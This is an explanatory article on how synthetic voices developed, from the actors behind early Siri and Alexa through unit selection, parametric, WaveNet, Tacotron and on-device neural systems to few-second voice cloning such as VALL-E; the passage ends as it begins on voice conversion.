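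Bennett thought she was recording general telephone voices. Her contract did not mention a product, and she says it basically let ScanSoft use her voice anywhere. In October 2011 another voice actor emailed her that the new iPhone sounded like her. She listened to Siri on Apple's website and recognised herself. ScanSoft had paid her by the hour, and Apple never paid her. She told The Hustle that she had not realised her recordings could be used to produce any sentence in her voice.

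She made this public in an October 2013 interview with CNN. Apple would not confirm it, but an audio forensics expert who compared the two voices told CNN he was "100 percent" certain they were the same, according to KGOU's *Siri, Who Are You?*

Siri's first Australian and British voices, those of Karen Jacobsen and Jon Briggs, also came from ScanSoft's recordings. Neither actor had an agreement with Apple. According to Bennett, none of the early Siri actors knew in advance that their voices would be used, and one became severely depressed over it. Someone at Apple asked another actor to stay anonymous so that customers could imagine whomever they liked. The early actors had signed no confidentiality agreements, so they were free to refuse. Bennett says that Apple pays its later actors to keep their identities secret.

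Alexa's first voice came from IVONA, a Polish company that Amazon bought in 2013. Amazon has never named the speaker. After asking professional voice actors, the journalist Brad Stone identified her in his book *Amazon Unbound* (2021) as Nina Rolle, a voice actor and singer from Boulder, Colorado. Rolle told Stone she was not allowed to talk about Amazon, according to Local 10's *Just released book reveals the voice behind Amazon's Alexa* (2021). Neither Rolle nor Amazon would confirm or deny the claim, so it is likely but unproven.

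According to Stone's account, as reported in Slashdot's *Voice Actor Reportedly Responsible For Amazon Alexa Revealed*, GM Voices, a recording company near Atlanta, produced samples of several candidates, and Amazon's managers spent months reviewing them. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, approved the final choice. ScanSoft had found Bennett through the same company, according to MacRumors' *Atlanta Voice Actress Susan Bennett Comes Forward as Original U.S. Voice* (2013). But Amazon was choosing a voice for one product, whereas the first Siri actors had made recordings that ScanSoft could use for anything.

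### The rival method

Statistical parametric synthesis, the only serious competitor to unit selection at the time, also starts from recordings, but the finished voice contains statistics about how the speaker sounds rather than the recordings themselves. It usually uses hidden Markov models (HMMs), which divide each speech sound into a few successive stages and store the average and spread of the acoustic measurements for each stage.

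In the process King's guide describes, a vocoder, a program that converts speech into measurements and back again, typically measures the recordings 200 times a second. Each measurement has 40 to 60 numbers for the balance of frequencies, one for pitch and about five for the noisy, breathy part of the voice. The computer groups the measurements by speech sound and context, merges contexts that make no audible difference, and then averages each group. For example, if it finds that "sh" is affected by the sound after it but not the sound before, it keeps separate averages for "sh" based only on the sound that follows.

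To speak, the device links the models for the sounds in the sentence. The models store each measurement's average at each stage and how fast it usually changes, and the device calculates a smooth curve that fits both. If it used only the averages, the pitch and frequency balance would stay constant during each stage and then jump at the next, which doesn't happen in real speech. The vocoder turns the smooth curve into sound.

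These voices tended to sound buzzy and muffled. The buzz comes mainly from the vocoder's oversimplified imitation of the vocal folds, a fault they share with the Speak & Spell. The muffling comes from averaging, which broadens and weakens the resonances of each vowel. Researchers reduced both faults with better vocoders and by artificially restoring some of the variation lost in averaging. But Merritt, Clark and colleagues (2016) point out in *Deep Neural Network-Guided Unit Selection Synthesis* that even with perfect averages, the vocoder limits how natural the speech can be. Unit selection avoids both problems because it plays pieces of real speech.

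In the Blizzard Challenges of 2005 and 2006, in which all teams built voices from the same recordings, one parametric system did better than its rivals on both naturalness and intelligibility. Zen and colleagues report this result, but add that even supporters of the method thought the best unit selection voices were better than the best parametric ones. The amount and quality of the recordings probably explain much of the difference. According to King's guide, unit selection can sound excellent with a very large and consistent database. With less speech, or less consistent speech, parametric synthesis has the advantage because its averaging smooths out inconsistencies that would cause bad joins. The benefit is greatest with less than four hours of speech, according to Acoustics Today.

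Averages are also much easier to change than recordings. By shifting the averages of an existing model, researchers could make it imitate a new speaker from a few minutes of speech. They could also blend two speakers or move gradually from a neutral style to a happy one. A unit selection system has no such averages to adjust. Its developers could process the recorded pieces to change how they sound, but this removes some of the naturalness that made the method attractive.

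Parametric voices took up little memory, too. Zen and colleagues mention voices of less than two megabytes, and intelligible ones of about 100 kilobytes. Fifteen hours of uncompressed speech, at 48,000 samples per second and two bytes per sample, takes up about five gigabytes. Their small size made parametric voices attractive for phones. Companies such as SVOX, which supplied Android's first synthesizer, sold them for mobile devices.

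### Apple's hybrid

Hybrid unit selection combines the two methods. As in parametric synthesis, a statistical model predicts what the sentence should sound like. The device then searches the database for recorded pieces that match the prediction, instead of sending it to a vocoder. Microsoft researchers published a system of this type in 2010, and King says that many companies adopted the approach.

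King classifies Alexa's early voice as a hybrid but lists early Siri under both the plain and hybrid forms. Apple calls the voice in iOS 9, its 2015 phone software, "traditional unit selection", which suggests Siri used the plain form until then. The hybrid Apple describes arrived with iOS 10 in 2016.

Apple built each of the new voices from at least 15 hours of speech, which it cut into one to two million half-phones. A language with 40 speech sounds has 80 kinds of half-phone, so the device would have an average of more than 12,000 versions of each to choose from. A neural network with three hidden layers of 512 units takes in the sound, its two neighbours on each side, and details such as stress and position in the sentence. It predicts the pitch, length and frequency balance that each half-phone should have, and how these should change at the joins. For pitch, which depends on the whole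 sentence, Apple used a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next.

For each feature, the network predicts a mean, μ, and a variance, σ². The mean is the most likely value, and the variance shows how much the value normally varies in that context. If a recorded piece has the value x, the cost for that feature is:

cost = (x − μ)² / 2σ²

Suppose the network predicts a pitch of 200 hertz and a candidate has 210. If pitch usually stays within about 5 hertz of the mean (σ = 5), the cost is 100/50, or 2. If it usually varies by about 20 hertz (σ = 20), the cost is 100/800, or 0.125, which is one-sixteenth as much for the same error. In Hunt and Black's system, the weight on a pitch error could differ between types of sound, but it was the same in every sentence. Apple's network in effect sets a new weight for every position. This is useful because errors are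 obvious where speech changes slowly, as in the middle of a vowel, and a precise match matters less where it changes quickly.

The remaining steps are the same as in plain unit selection. A Viterbi search finds the best-scoring sequence of pieces, and the device overlaps them slightly where their waves are most alike. To make the system fast and small enough for a phone, Apple removed less useful pieces from the database and narrowed down the candidates before the search. Capes, Coles and colleagues (2017) report in *Siri On-Device Deep Learning-Guided Unit Selection Text-to-Speech System* that the system ran on hundreds of millions of devices.

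Apple tested the new voices by playing listeners the iOS 9 and iOS 10 versions in pairs. Listeners preferred the iOS 10 version for all 13 voices, with at least half of the preferences each time. The test shows that Siri improved, but not how much the neural network contributed, because Apple had also compressed the audio better and raised the sampling rate from 22,000 to 48,000 samples per second, which preserves more of the high frequencies. Merritt and colleagues provide more direct evidence that neural networks help. They compared neural networks with HMMs as guides for a hybrid system, and the neural networks did better.

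Apple wrote in 2017 that generating the sound wave itself with a neural network was still too slow for a product. It later compared its hybrid voice with a fully neural one.

### One speaker, one manner

A unit selection voice has the speaking style of its recordings. The device barely alters the recorded pieces, so each style, such as cheerful or angry, needs its own database. Alan Black described this limitation in *Unit selection and emotional speech* (2003), seven years after his paper with Hunt.

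Black describes two weather voices that his group made from the same speaker reading the same 100 sentences, once in an upbeat style and once plainly, as in a news bulletin. Both voices sounded excellent. People who wanted to know the weather tended to prefer the plain voice, while those who wanted an impressive demonstration preferred the upbeat one. Black calls these results anecdotal. The group could not have turned one voice into the other without the second set of recordings.

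Even stressing a particular word required extra recordings. Black read 548 sentences with emphasis on every other word, and his group built a voice that took its stressed sounds only from the stressed words. Listeners could always tell which word the voice was emphasising, but the emphasis sounded unnatural in about 15 per cent of cases. Recording speech in these ways is also hard on the speaker. One actor had trouble speaking normally for two days after recording 120 shouted sentences.

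The database also captures moods the actors did not intend. Black suspected that synthetic voices often sound bored because the actors have spent hours in a small room reading thousands of sentences. Many users thought the first Siri had a bit of an attitude, which Bennett puts down to her own dry sense of humour and to tiredness at the end of the four-hour sessions.

Changing the speaker requires new recordings. When Apple wanted a new American voice for iOS 11 in 2017, it considered hundreds of candidates and recorded more than 20 hours of speech with the one it chose. A hybrid system still needs these recordings even though it uses a neural network, because it plays back pieces of them.

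For the same reason, unit selection was of little use for impersonation. To copy someone's voice, a fraudster would have needed many hours of that person's speech, recorded under consistent conditions and accurately transcribed. Politicians and broadcasters may have spoken for that long in public, but in different rooms, through different microphones and in different moods. King notes that developers generally can't build unit selection voices from existing recordings such as audiobooks. Parametric systems could learn from such material and needed only minutes of speech to adapt to a new speaker, but their buzzy sound would have revealed many of the copies as fake.

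These systems reproduced the voices of the actors who had made the recordings. An iPhone could speak sentences in Bennett's voice that she had never said or approved. But few listeners would have taken them for her own words, since they knew the voice as Siri's. Bennett says most people don't recognise her when she speaks in public.

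## What changed when neural networks began to produce the sound?

Until 2016, companies had to choose between the natural sound of unit selection and the flexibility of parametric voices. That September, DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, published WaveNet, a neural network that calculates the speech wave directly, without recorded pieces or a conventional vocoder. WaveNet sounded better than both older methods but was far too slow for a product. By October 2017 Google Assistant was using a faster version, and by 2021 Apple could run a similar system on a phone.

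### How WaveNet works

Digital sound is a list of numbers called samples, and WaveNet generates 16,000 of them for each second of speech, one at a time. From the samples so far, the network calculates a probability for every value the next sample could have. The program draws one value at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the list and starts again. Van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*, write the probability of a whole wave as the product of these steps:

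p(x1, …, xT | h) = p(x1 | h) × p(x2 | x1, h) × p(x3 | x1, x2, h) × … × p(xT | x1, …, xT−1, h)

Here x1 to xT are the samples, h is information about the text, and the vertical bar means "given".

WaveNet can combine thousands of earlier samples in much more complicated ways than the Speak & Spell's filter, which took a weighted sum of the last ten. It also produces a probability for each possible value of the next sample instead of a single prediction. Sound files usually allow 65,536 values per sample, which would require as many probabilities each time. DeepMind reduced this to 256 values, spaced more closely for quiet sounds than for loud ones.

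The network needs enough earlier samples to recognise patterns in speech. Its convolutional layers apply the same small calculation at every point in time. If each layer combined two neighbouring values, ten layers would cover only 11 samples, or less than a thousandth of a second. WaveNet instead uses dilated convolutions, which skip some values. One layer combines values one step apart, the next two steps apart, then four, and so on up to 512. Ten layers then cover 1 + (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 1,024 samples, with about the same amount of calculation.

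DeepMind stacked several such blocks, so its text-to-speech version covered 240 milliseconds of audio, or about 3,800 samples, which is long enough for a few speech sounds but too short for the melody of a sentence. When the network received only the text information, it sometimes stressed the wrong words. DeepMind fixed this with a second model that predicted the pitch 200 times a second. Another model predicted how long each sound should last, and a conventional front-end supplied the pronunciation.

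Without any text to read, the WaveNet model generated babble that mixed real words with invented ones and included breaths and mouth noises, according to *WaveNet*, a post announcing the research (van den Oord and Dieleman, 2016). The model learned whatever was in its training recordings, including their acoustics, whereas a vocoder reproduces only the features its designers chose to measure.

DeepMind compared WaveNet with Google's best parametric system and its best hybrid unit selection system. In each language, all three systems used the same recordings of one professional speaker, which ran to 24.6 hours in American English and 34.8 hours in Mandarin. Paid native speakers rated 100 new sentences, and DeepMind discarded the roughly 40 per cent of ratings that came from people without headphones.

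| Mean opinion score | American English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| Hybrid unit selection | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| Recordings of the speaker | 4.55 | 4.21 |

In English, WaveNet halved the gap in ratings between the best older system, the hybrid, and real speech, from 0.69 to 0.34 points. When listeners compared the two systems' versions of the same sentence, they preferred WaveNet 49 per cent of the time and the hybrid 20 per cent, and had no preference in the rest. Part of the remaining gap may come from the cut to 256 values, since ratings of the speaker's own recordings fell from 4.55 to 4.46 when DeepMind made the same cut to them.

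### Two minutes for one second of speech

A device that plays 24,000 samples per second needs a new sample every 42 microseconds. WaveNet performs about 60 operations in a row for each sample. Starting an operation on a graphics processor takes about 5 microseconds, so an ordinary program needs 60 × 5 = 300 microseconds per sample just to start the operations, which is about seven times the time available.

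DeepMind measured a speed of 172 samples per second on a graphics processor. One second of speech contains 24,000 samples, so it takes about 140 seconds to generate, and a five-second weather report takes nearly 12 minutes. Adding processors helps little, because the network can't begin a sample until the previous one is finished. Training doesn't have this problem, because the whole recording is available from the start and the network can predict all of its samples at once.

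Smaller networks were faster. In February 2017 the Chinese company Baidu described a complete neural system that could generate speech in less time than it took to play. However, *Deep Voice* (Arık, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2017) reports that the best-sounding versions still took slightly longer than that, and that speeding them up lowered the quality.

### The version in Google Assistant

On 4 October 2017, Google began using WaveNet for Google Assistant's American English and Japanese voices, two months after Apple had judged it too demanding for a product. The new version was 1,000 times faster than the original and took 50 milliseconds to generate one second of speech, according to *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant* (van den Oord and Walters, 2017). It also produced 24,000 samples per second instead of 16,000, and each sample could take any of 65,536 values. It ran in Google's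 data centres, so the phone or speaker only had to play the audio.

DeepMind achieved this speed through distillation, in which a trained network teaches another. The "student" starts with random noise, one number for each sample of the finished wave, and converts it into speech:

xt = zt × st + μt

Here zt is the noise at time t and xt is the resulting sample. The network calculates the scale st and the shift μt from the earlier noise values, not from the earlier samples. All the noise is available from the start, so the student can calculate every sample at the same time. DeepMind used four networks in a row, each applied to the output of the one before, because a single pass sounded worse.

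The original WaveNet, the "teacher", calculates how probable each sample in the student's wave is, given the samples before it. It can do this quickly because the whole wave already exists, as in training. DeepMind then adjusts the student so that its range of outputs moves closer to the teacher's.

Training the student simply to produce the most probable wave would not work. In a steady hiss, for example, the most probable value at every moment is zero, but a row of zeros is silence. Van den Oord, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Parallel WaveNet* that the most probable waves for speech are almost silent too, so they also rewarded the student for keeping its output varied. It still tended to whisper until they required its loudness in each frequency range to match that of real speech. They also penalised bad pronunciation.

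The student produced more than 500,000 samples per second on the graphics processor that had managed 172 with the original WaveNet. At that rate, each second of speech takes about 48 milliseconds to generate, in line with Google's figure for the Assistant. Listeners gave the student and the teacher the same average score, 4.41, compared with 4.19 for the hybrid unit selection voice from the same speaker. The faster version therefore kept WaveNet's advantage over unit selection, but by 2017 that advantage was only about a fifth of a point for a speaker with 65 hours of recordings.

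### Tacotron 2 and neural vocoders

WaveNet still relied on a front-end and separate models to supply the pronunciation and timing of each sound. Google researchers replaced most of these with one neural network in Tacotron 2, which Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017) describe in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*. This network turns spelled-out text into a mel spectrogram, and a modified WaveNet turns the spectrogram into sound. A network that turns spectrograms into sound is called a neural vocoder.

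The mel spectrogram has 80 frames per second, each divided into 80 frequency ranges. The network predicts each frame from the previous frames and the text, using a mechanism called attention to weight each letter by its relevance to that frame. The largest weights should move through the sentence from left to right. If they jump ahead or back, the voice skips or repeats words, so the network also uses the weights from earlier frames. After each frame, it estimates the probability that the sentence is over and stops when this exceeds one half.

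The spectrogram already contains the pitch and timing, which makes the vocoder's task easier. A 12-layer WaveNet that used only about the previous 10 milliseconds scored 4.48, almost as high as the 4.53 for a 30-layer version that used the previous 256 milliseconds.

Averaging still blurred the spectrograms, because Google trained the spectrogram network to minimise its squared error, which favours an average reading. A vocoder trained on sharp spectrograms from real recordings handled the blurred ones poorly and scored 4.36. Google got the 4.53 by training the vocoder on the spectrogram network's blurred predictions instead, so that it learned to produce clear speech from them.

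The speaker's real recordings scored 4.58, so Tacotron 2 came very close. But when listeners compared the two directly, they slightly preferred the recordings, mostly because the system sometimes mispronounced a word. The test sentences also resembled the training text. On 37 news headlines, Tacotron 2 scored 4.15 and a WaveNet with a conventional front end scored 4.14. Listeners found Tacotron 2's delivery more natural, but it had trouble with names.

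Shen and colleagues examined the errors in another 100 sentences. One sentence had a skipped word and six had mispronunciations, but 23 had unnatural prosody, such as stress on the wrong word. Neural networks had greatly improved the sound of the voice but still could not reliably determine how a sentence should be read. WaveNet's random draws did not solve this either, because its pitch and timing came from models that also minimised squared error.

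The original WaveNet was still too slow as a vocoder. In *Efficient Neural Audio Synthesis*, Kalchbrenner, Elsen and colleagues (2018) replaced it with WaveRNN, which has a single recurrent layer. Because this layer keeps a running summary of the sound so far, WaveRNN needs five main operations per sample, compared with 60 in WaveNet's deep stack of layers. It also chooses each sample's value in two steps, first a coarse value out of 256 and then a fine one out of 256, which covers all 65,536 possibilities. On a graphics processor it generated 96,000 samples per second, four times the playback rate. Listeners heard no significant difference from WaveNet.

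To fit WaveRNN on a phone, the researchers removed about 95 per cent of the network's connections during training, starting with the weakest. They found that a large network with most of its connections removed sounded better than a small network with the same number of connections. They estimated speeds of about 30,000 samples per second on one common phone processor and about 20,000 on a slower one. Playback needs 24,000, so only the faster processor could keep up. Quality fell a little. In 273 of 800 ratings, listeners judged the phone version worse than the full WaveRNN, and in 71 they judged it better.

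Researchers have since developed many other neural vocoders, and most of the popular ones accept the same kind of mel spectrogram. According to King, neural vocoders made joining recorded pieces obsolete, and Tacotron 2 went into wide commercial use. But some devices still use hybrid unit selection voices because these need little computing power.

### Apple moves the whole system onto the phone

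Apple announced a neural voice for Siri in June 2019, as part of iOS 13. On stage, Apple played the old and new voices reading complex sentences. Engadget's *Siri now sounds more like a human* (2019) reported that the old voice sometimes hiccuped, while the new one sounded much smoother. In 2021, iOS 14.5 added two more American voices, which Apple (2021) said were also neural.

*On-Device Neural Speech Synthesis* (Achanta, Antony and colleagues, 2021) describes how Apple got a neural speech system to run on a phone. Speech generated on the phone works without an internet connection, starts sooner, and keeps the text private. The system combines modified versions of Tacotron 2 and WaveRNN. Apple gave the Tacotron network speech sounds, word boundaries and punctuation instead of letters, which reduced mispronunciations. It also restricted the attention mechanism to moving forward through the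 text without skipping anything.

Apple tested the result by building a hybrid unit selection voice and a neural voice from the same recordings. At least 15 American listeners rated each of 200 sentences. Some sentences resembled the recorded scripts, while others came from sources such as Wikipedia and news articles.

| Mean opinion score | Hybrid unit selection | Neural | Recordings of the speaker |
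|---|---|---|---|
| Female voice, all sentences | 3.70 | 4.37 | 4.63 |
| Female voice, familiar text | 4.15 | 4.53 | – |
| Female voice, unfamiliar text | 3.44 | 4.28 | – |
| Male voice, all sentences | 3.87 | 4.35 | 4.62 |
| Male voice, familiar text | 4.10 | 4.48 | – |
| Male voice, unfamiliar text | 3.70 | 4.28 | – |

For the female voice, the neural system closed about 70 per cent of the gap between the hybrid and real speech. It scored 0.38 points higher than the hybrid on familiar text and 0.84 points higher on unfamiliar text, for which the hybrid's database has fewer good matches. The neural voice also scored lower on unfamiliar text than on familiar text, but only by a quarter of a point.

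The neural voice also took up much less storage. The hybrid needed 458 megabytes, mostly for recorded pieces. The neural system needed about 73 megabytes because it stored only the settings of its two networks, which took up 70 and 2.5 megabytes. The smaller size makes it easier to send new voices to millions of phones. The neural system used more working memory while running, 11 megabytes compared with 2.6, but a modern phone has plenty.

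### Making it fast enough

At first, Apple's neural system took ten times as long as the hybrid to start speaking. Streaming removed most of this delay. The phone processes the text once, then generates the spectrogram in pieces, each covering 100 milliseconds of speech. The vocoder starts as soon as it receives the first frame, and the phone plays the sound while both networks are still processing the rest of the sentence.

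On the two phones that Apple tested, the first sound came 179 milliseconds after the request for speech on one and 158 milliseconds on the other. These figures exclude the time Siri needs to understand a question and find an answer. Streaming only works if the phone generates speech faster than it plays it; otherwise the voice would stop mid-sentence. One phone generated speech at about one and a half times playback speed and the other at three times.

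The vocoder was the slowest part, so Apple made it smaller. Apple cut the running summary from 896 numbers to 512 and went back to 256 possible values per sample, with a filter to limit the extra noise. It also had the vocoder produce two samples per step. Half of the summary predicts the next sample and the other half predicts the one after, so the phone can do the most demanding calculation once for both.

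That calculation multiplies the 512 numbers by a table of 1,536 × 512 weights, which takes about 786,000 multiplications. Producing two samples per step instead of one cuts the steps needed for a second of speech from 24,000 to 12,000, and the multiplications from about 19 billion to about 9.4 billion. The Speak & Spell's filter used 160,000 multiplications for each second of speech.

Apple first tried running the vocoder on the neural engine, a part of the phone's chip designed for neural networks. Such hardware works best on large parallel calculations, whereas WaveRNN does a long series of small ones. To avoid starting and stopping the neural engine for every step, Apple copied the vocoder's calculation 120 times into one network with 6,726 layers. The neural engine could not generate random numbers, so the main processor supplied them.

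Even then, the vocoder ran at only 1.6 times playback speed. It reached 3.3 times on a machine learning accelerator attached to the main processor, but Apple measured the two speeds on different phones, which may explain part of the difference. On the faster phone, the vocoder ran on the high-performance cores and the less demanding spectrogram network ran on the energy-saving ones.

Generating more samples per second would have made the voice sound brighter, but the speech would have taken longer to generate. Apple kept to 24,000 samples per second, which can't represent frequencies above 12,000 hertz, and filled in the higher frequencies with a quieter mirror image of the lower ones. According to Achanta and colleagues, the result is almost indistinguishable from speech recorded at 48,000 samples per second.

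### Still one speaker in a studio

The networks behind the iOS 13 voice learned from an actor's recordings. Software then generated all the sound that the phone played, without audio clips from human actors, as MacStories reported. 9to5Mac reported that the 2021 voices also began with "source talent recordings". Apple's test system used 36 hours of speech for the female voice and 22 for the male one, more than the 10 to 20 hours Apple had reported for its hybrid voices. Tacotron 2 used 24.6 hours from one professional speaker, and WaveRNN used 44 hours.

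According to King, these models could learn from existing recordings such as audiobooks, but companies still needed to record professional actors in studios to reach commercial quality.

Neural networks made it easier to build a good voice from fewer recordings. DeepMind trained one network on four English speakers and compared it with separate hybrid unit selection voices. The network scored 4.41 against 4.19 for the speaker with 65 hours of recordings, and 4.47 against 3.65 for one with 10 hours. The speakers differed in other ways too, so the amount of speech may not fully explain why the second gain was larger. But a shared network can learn from all its speakers what speech in general sounds like, and the original WaveNet had already modelled speech better when trained on 109 people than on one. The smallest set of recordings in DeepMind's comparison was nine hours long, but later models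 can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech.

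## How can a model speak in a voice it has heard for a few seconds?

The neural voices of Siri and Google Assistant each needed many hours of an actor's speech. A model can copy a voice from a three-second recording only if it has already learned how speech works from thousands of other people. The recording then only needs to supply what is particular to that speaker. Researchers first applied this idea to hidden Markov models (HMMs), partly to help people who were losing their voices.

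### From an hour to five minutes

Motor neurone disease weakens the muscles, and most people who have it can't speak by the time they die. Many use a communication aid that reads out what they type, but for a long time these devices offered only a few voices, usually with American accents, even in Britain. According to Acoustics Today, DECtalk's Perfect Paul was so much clearer than the alternatives that women often chose it too. When several users met, it could be hard to tell whose device had spoken.

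Voice banking means recording a person's speech before it deteriorates, to make a synthetic voice for later use. Timothy Bunnell's laboratory at a children's hospital in Delaware began experimenting with it in the mid-1990s, using diphones. The laboratory's later unit selection service, ModelTalker, needed 1,600 utterances, or roughly an hour of continuous speech, which is a lot for someone who is already ill. A unit selection voice also plays back the recordings themselves, so any slurring in them remains audible.

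Yamagishi, Veaux and colleagues (2012), in *Speech synthesis technologies for individuals with vocal disabilities*, describe a method that needs only five to seven minutes. It starts with an "average voice", an HMM system trained on several speakers, and adapts it to a new one. Five minutes of speech can't contain every sound in every context, so the computer puts similar sounds into groups and estimates one change for each group:

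new average = A × old average + b

Here A is a table of weights and b is a fixed shift, both estimated from whatever the person said. If the recorded vowels have higher resonances than those of the average voice, the change also raises the resonances of unrecorded vowels in the same group.

This work probably gave voice cloning its name. Adaptation clones the symptoms of a disease along with the voice, so the researchers also had to repair the cloned voice. An HMM system has separate models for timing, pitch, breathiness and the balance of frequencies, so a healthy speaker's model can replace any one of them. In an informal interview, the group recorded five minutes of speech from a man in Edinburgh who had had motor neurone disease for three years. They built a voice from the recording and replaced some of its models with those from his brother's voice. His family responded very positively.

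In *Towards Personalized Synthesized Voices for Individuals with Vocal Disabilities*, Veaux, Yamagishi and King (2013) tested such a repair on a 45-year-old Scottish man. They had recorded him just after his diagnosis, when his speech was still unaffected, and again ten months later. Forty listeners wrote down nonsense sentences spoken by three synthetic voices. They got 26 per cent of the words wrong with the voice built from the early recording, 53 per cent with the one built from the later recording, and 36 per cent with the repaired voice. The repair also raised the later voice's similarity to the early one from 2.61 to 3.09 out of 5, compared with 2.05 for the unadapted average voice. He was the only patient with a healthy recording, so the test can't show how well the method works for others.

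### A voice as 256 numbers

HMM adaptation produces a new version of the model for each speaker. In 2018 Google researchers instead built one model for all speakers and gave it a description of the desired voice along with the text. The description came from a network trained for speaker verification, or checking identity by voice (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, 2018).

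The network, called a speaker encoder, turns a recording of any length into a list of 256 numbers, the speaker embedding. Google trained it on 36 million short utterances from 18,000 people, adjusting it until recordings of the same person gave similar lists and recordings of different people gave different ones. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity. If the squares of the numbers in each list add up to 1, it is simply the sum of the products of matching numbers:

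similarity = a1 × b1 + a2 × b2 + … + a256 × b256

If each embedding had two numbers instead of 256, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) would have a similarity of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

A version of Tacotron 2 received the embedding together with each speech sound and produced a mel spectrogram, which a WaveNet turned into audio. Google trained the encoder separately, which made the data much easier to collect. Tacotron needs fairly clean recordings with transcripts, but the encoder can learn from noisy speech without transcripts. A variety of speakers mattered more to the encoder than clean recordings. When Google increased the number of people in the encoder's training data from about 1,200 to 18,000, the similarity of the copied voices to the originals rose from 2.23 to 3.03 out of 5.

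In a test with mostly British speakers, listeners gave two real recordings of the same person 4.67 for similarity, and recordings of two different people of the same sex 2.25. The copies scored 3.28, a little below the midpoint between those two scores. They generally had the right pitch and resonances, but the accent was sometimes wrong. The encoder had been trained only on North American speech. A verification program given examples of both real and copied voices told them apart with an error rate of about 3 per cent.

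The similarity score rose from 2.85 with one second of reference speech to 3.31 with three seconds, but was only 3.18 with ten. Jia and colleagues attribute the lack of further improvement to the small size of the embedding. They also fed random embeddings into the system and got natural-sounding voices that didn't belong to any real person.

### How VALL-E continues a recording

In January 2023 Microsoft researchers published VALL-E, which uses the recording itself instead of reducing it to an embedding. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies language modeling to speech. A language model predicts what comes next in a text from what came before, and VALL-E predicts how a three-second recording would continue if the speaker went on to say the new sentence.

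A codec called EnCodec first turns the recording into audio tokens. It divides each second of sound into 75 frames and describes each frame with a list of numbers. It then finds the closest match in a codebook of 1,024 stored lists and records that match's position. Because the match is imperfect, the codec looks up the remaining difference in another codebook, and repeats this step until it has used eight codebooks.

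The same process works for a single number. Suppose the number is 7.3 and the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10. The closest match is 5, which leaves 2.3. If the next codebook contains 0, 1 and 2, the closest match to 2.3 is 2, which leaves an error of 0.3. In speech, the early codebooks capture broad properties such as the speaker's identity, and the later ones add fine detail.

Three seconds of speech therefore become 3 × 75 × 8 = 1,800 tokens. Each token has one of 1,024 possible values and takes 10 bits, so the recording takes up 18,000 bits. The same recording would take up about 1.15 million bits as 72,000 ordinary 16-bit samples.

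Next, a front-end converts the recording's transcript and the new sentence into speech sounds. VALL-E's language model receives these sounds, followed by the recording's 225 tokens from the first codebook. It then adds new tokens from the same codebook one at a time, drawing each at random as WaveNet draws its samples. VALL-E takes 75 such steps for each second of speech, compared with WaveNet's 16,000.

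Another network fills in the tokens for the other seven codebooks, one codebook at a time. It handles all frames at once and always picks the most probable token. Five seconds of new speech therefore takes 375 random draws and seven further passes, instead of 3,000 draws. The codec's decoder then turns the tokens into a sound wave.

Microsoft trained the language model to predict the next token in 10- to 20-second audiobook excerpts, not specifically to copy voices. An excerpt nearly always continues in the same voice, so the model has to take the speaker into account to predict well. When the researchers withheld the short sample of the target voice from the language model, an automatic measure of similarity to that voice fell from 0.585 to 0.236, even though the network for the other codebooks still received the sample.

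The training data contained 60,000 hours of English speech from about 7,000 speakers, at least 100 times as much as earlier systems used. Nobody had transcribed these recordings, so Microsoft transcribed them with speech recognition software and accepted some errors.

In a test with 40 speakers who were not in VALL-E's training data, listeners rated the similarity of its speech to the speakers' voices at 4.38 out of 5. Real recordings of the speakers scored 4.5, and YourTTS, a leading earlier system, scored 3.45. Only six people gave these ratings. On a second set of speakers with more varied accents, VALL-E scored 3.81 and real recordings scored 4.29. Wang and colleagues attribute VALL-E's lower score to its training data, because audiobooks contain few strong accents.

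VALL-E copies the echo and emotion in a recording, such as anger, as well as the voice. The delivery varies from run to run. In one example, VALL-E stressed "must" in "I must do something about it" the second time but not the first. Some words came out unclear, missing or repeated, as with Tacotron 2. Speech recognition software got 5.9 per cent of VALL-E's words wrong, compared with 2.2 per cent for real speech.

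King calls this combination of a language model and a codec the most important current approach.

### Diffusion and flow models

Other generative voice models start with random noise and gradually turn it into speech. This method comes from image generation, and King explains that it suits speech because a spectrogram can be treated as an image.

To train a diffusion model, researchers add noise to real spectrograms and have a network learn to remove it. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time, guided by the text and a sample of the voice. Flow matching is a related method that teaches the network which way to move from noise towards speech. In its simplest form, each training example lies on a straight line between the two:

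x = (1 − t) × noise + t × speech

Here t runs from 0 to 1, and the network learns to estimate the direction speech − noise. If one point has the value −1 in the noise and 3 in the real spectrogram, the direction at that point is 4. Each time t increases by a quarter, the value rises by 1, so four steps take it from −1 to 3. When the network generates new speech, there is no real spectrogram from which to calculate the direction, so the network estimates it again at every step.

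These models are usually one component of a larger system. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download. In one version, a language model produces 25 tokens per second of speech, a flow model turns them into a mel spectrogram, and a neural vocoder turns that into sound. The flow model needs a few later tokens before it can begin, which delays the first sound. Another version produces 12.5 frames per second of speech, with 16 tokens each, so it needs only a small decoder and no flow model. The smaller model took 138 milliseconds to produce its first sound in the version with the flow model and 97 in the version without it. But on long English texts, the larger model had an error rate of 1.2 per cent with the flow model, compared with 2.8 per cent without it.

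A model designed for another purpose can also learn to copy voices. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) starts with a diffusion model that generates videos with sound. The researchers added one small layer, trained the model a little further, and gave it both a reference recording and a speaker embedding. In a test with 30 speakers, its copies were closer to the real voices than those of five dedicated voice-cloning systems, as measured by three verification networks.

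### Changing a live speaker's voice

Voice conversion starts from one person's speech instead of text and produces the same words in another person's voice. King writes that researchers have worked on this since the 1980s, at first to give TTS systems a wider range of voices. Early systems were impractical for most uses because they learned from pairs of recordings in which two people said the same sentences.

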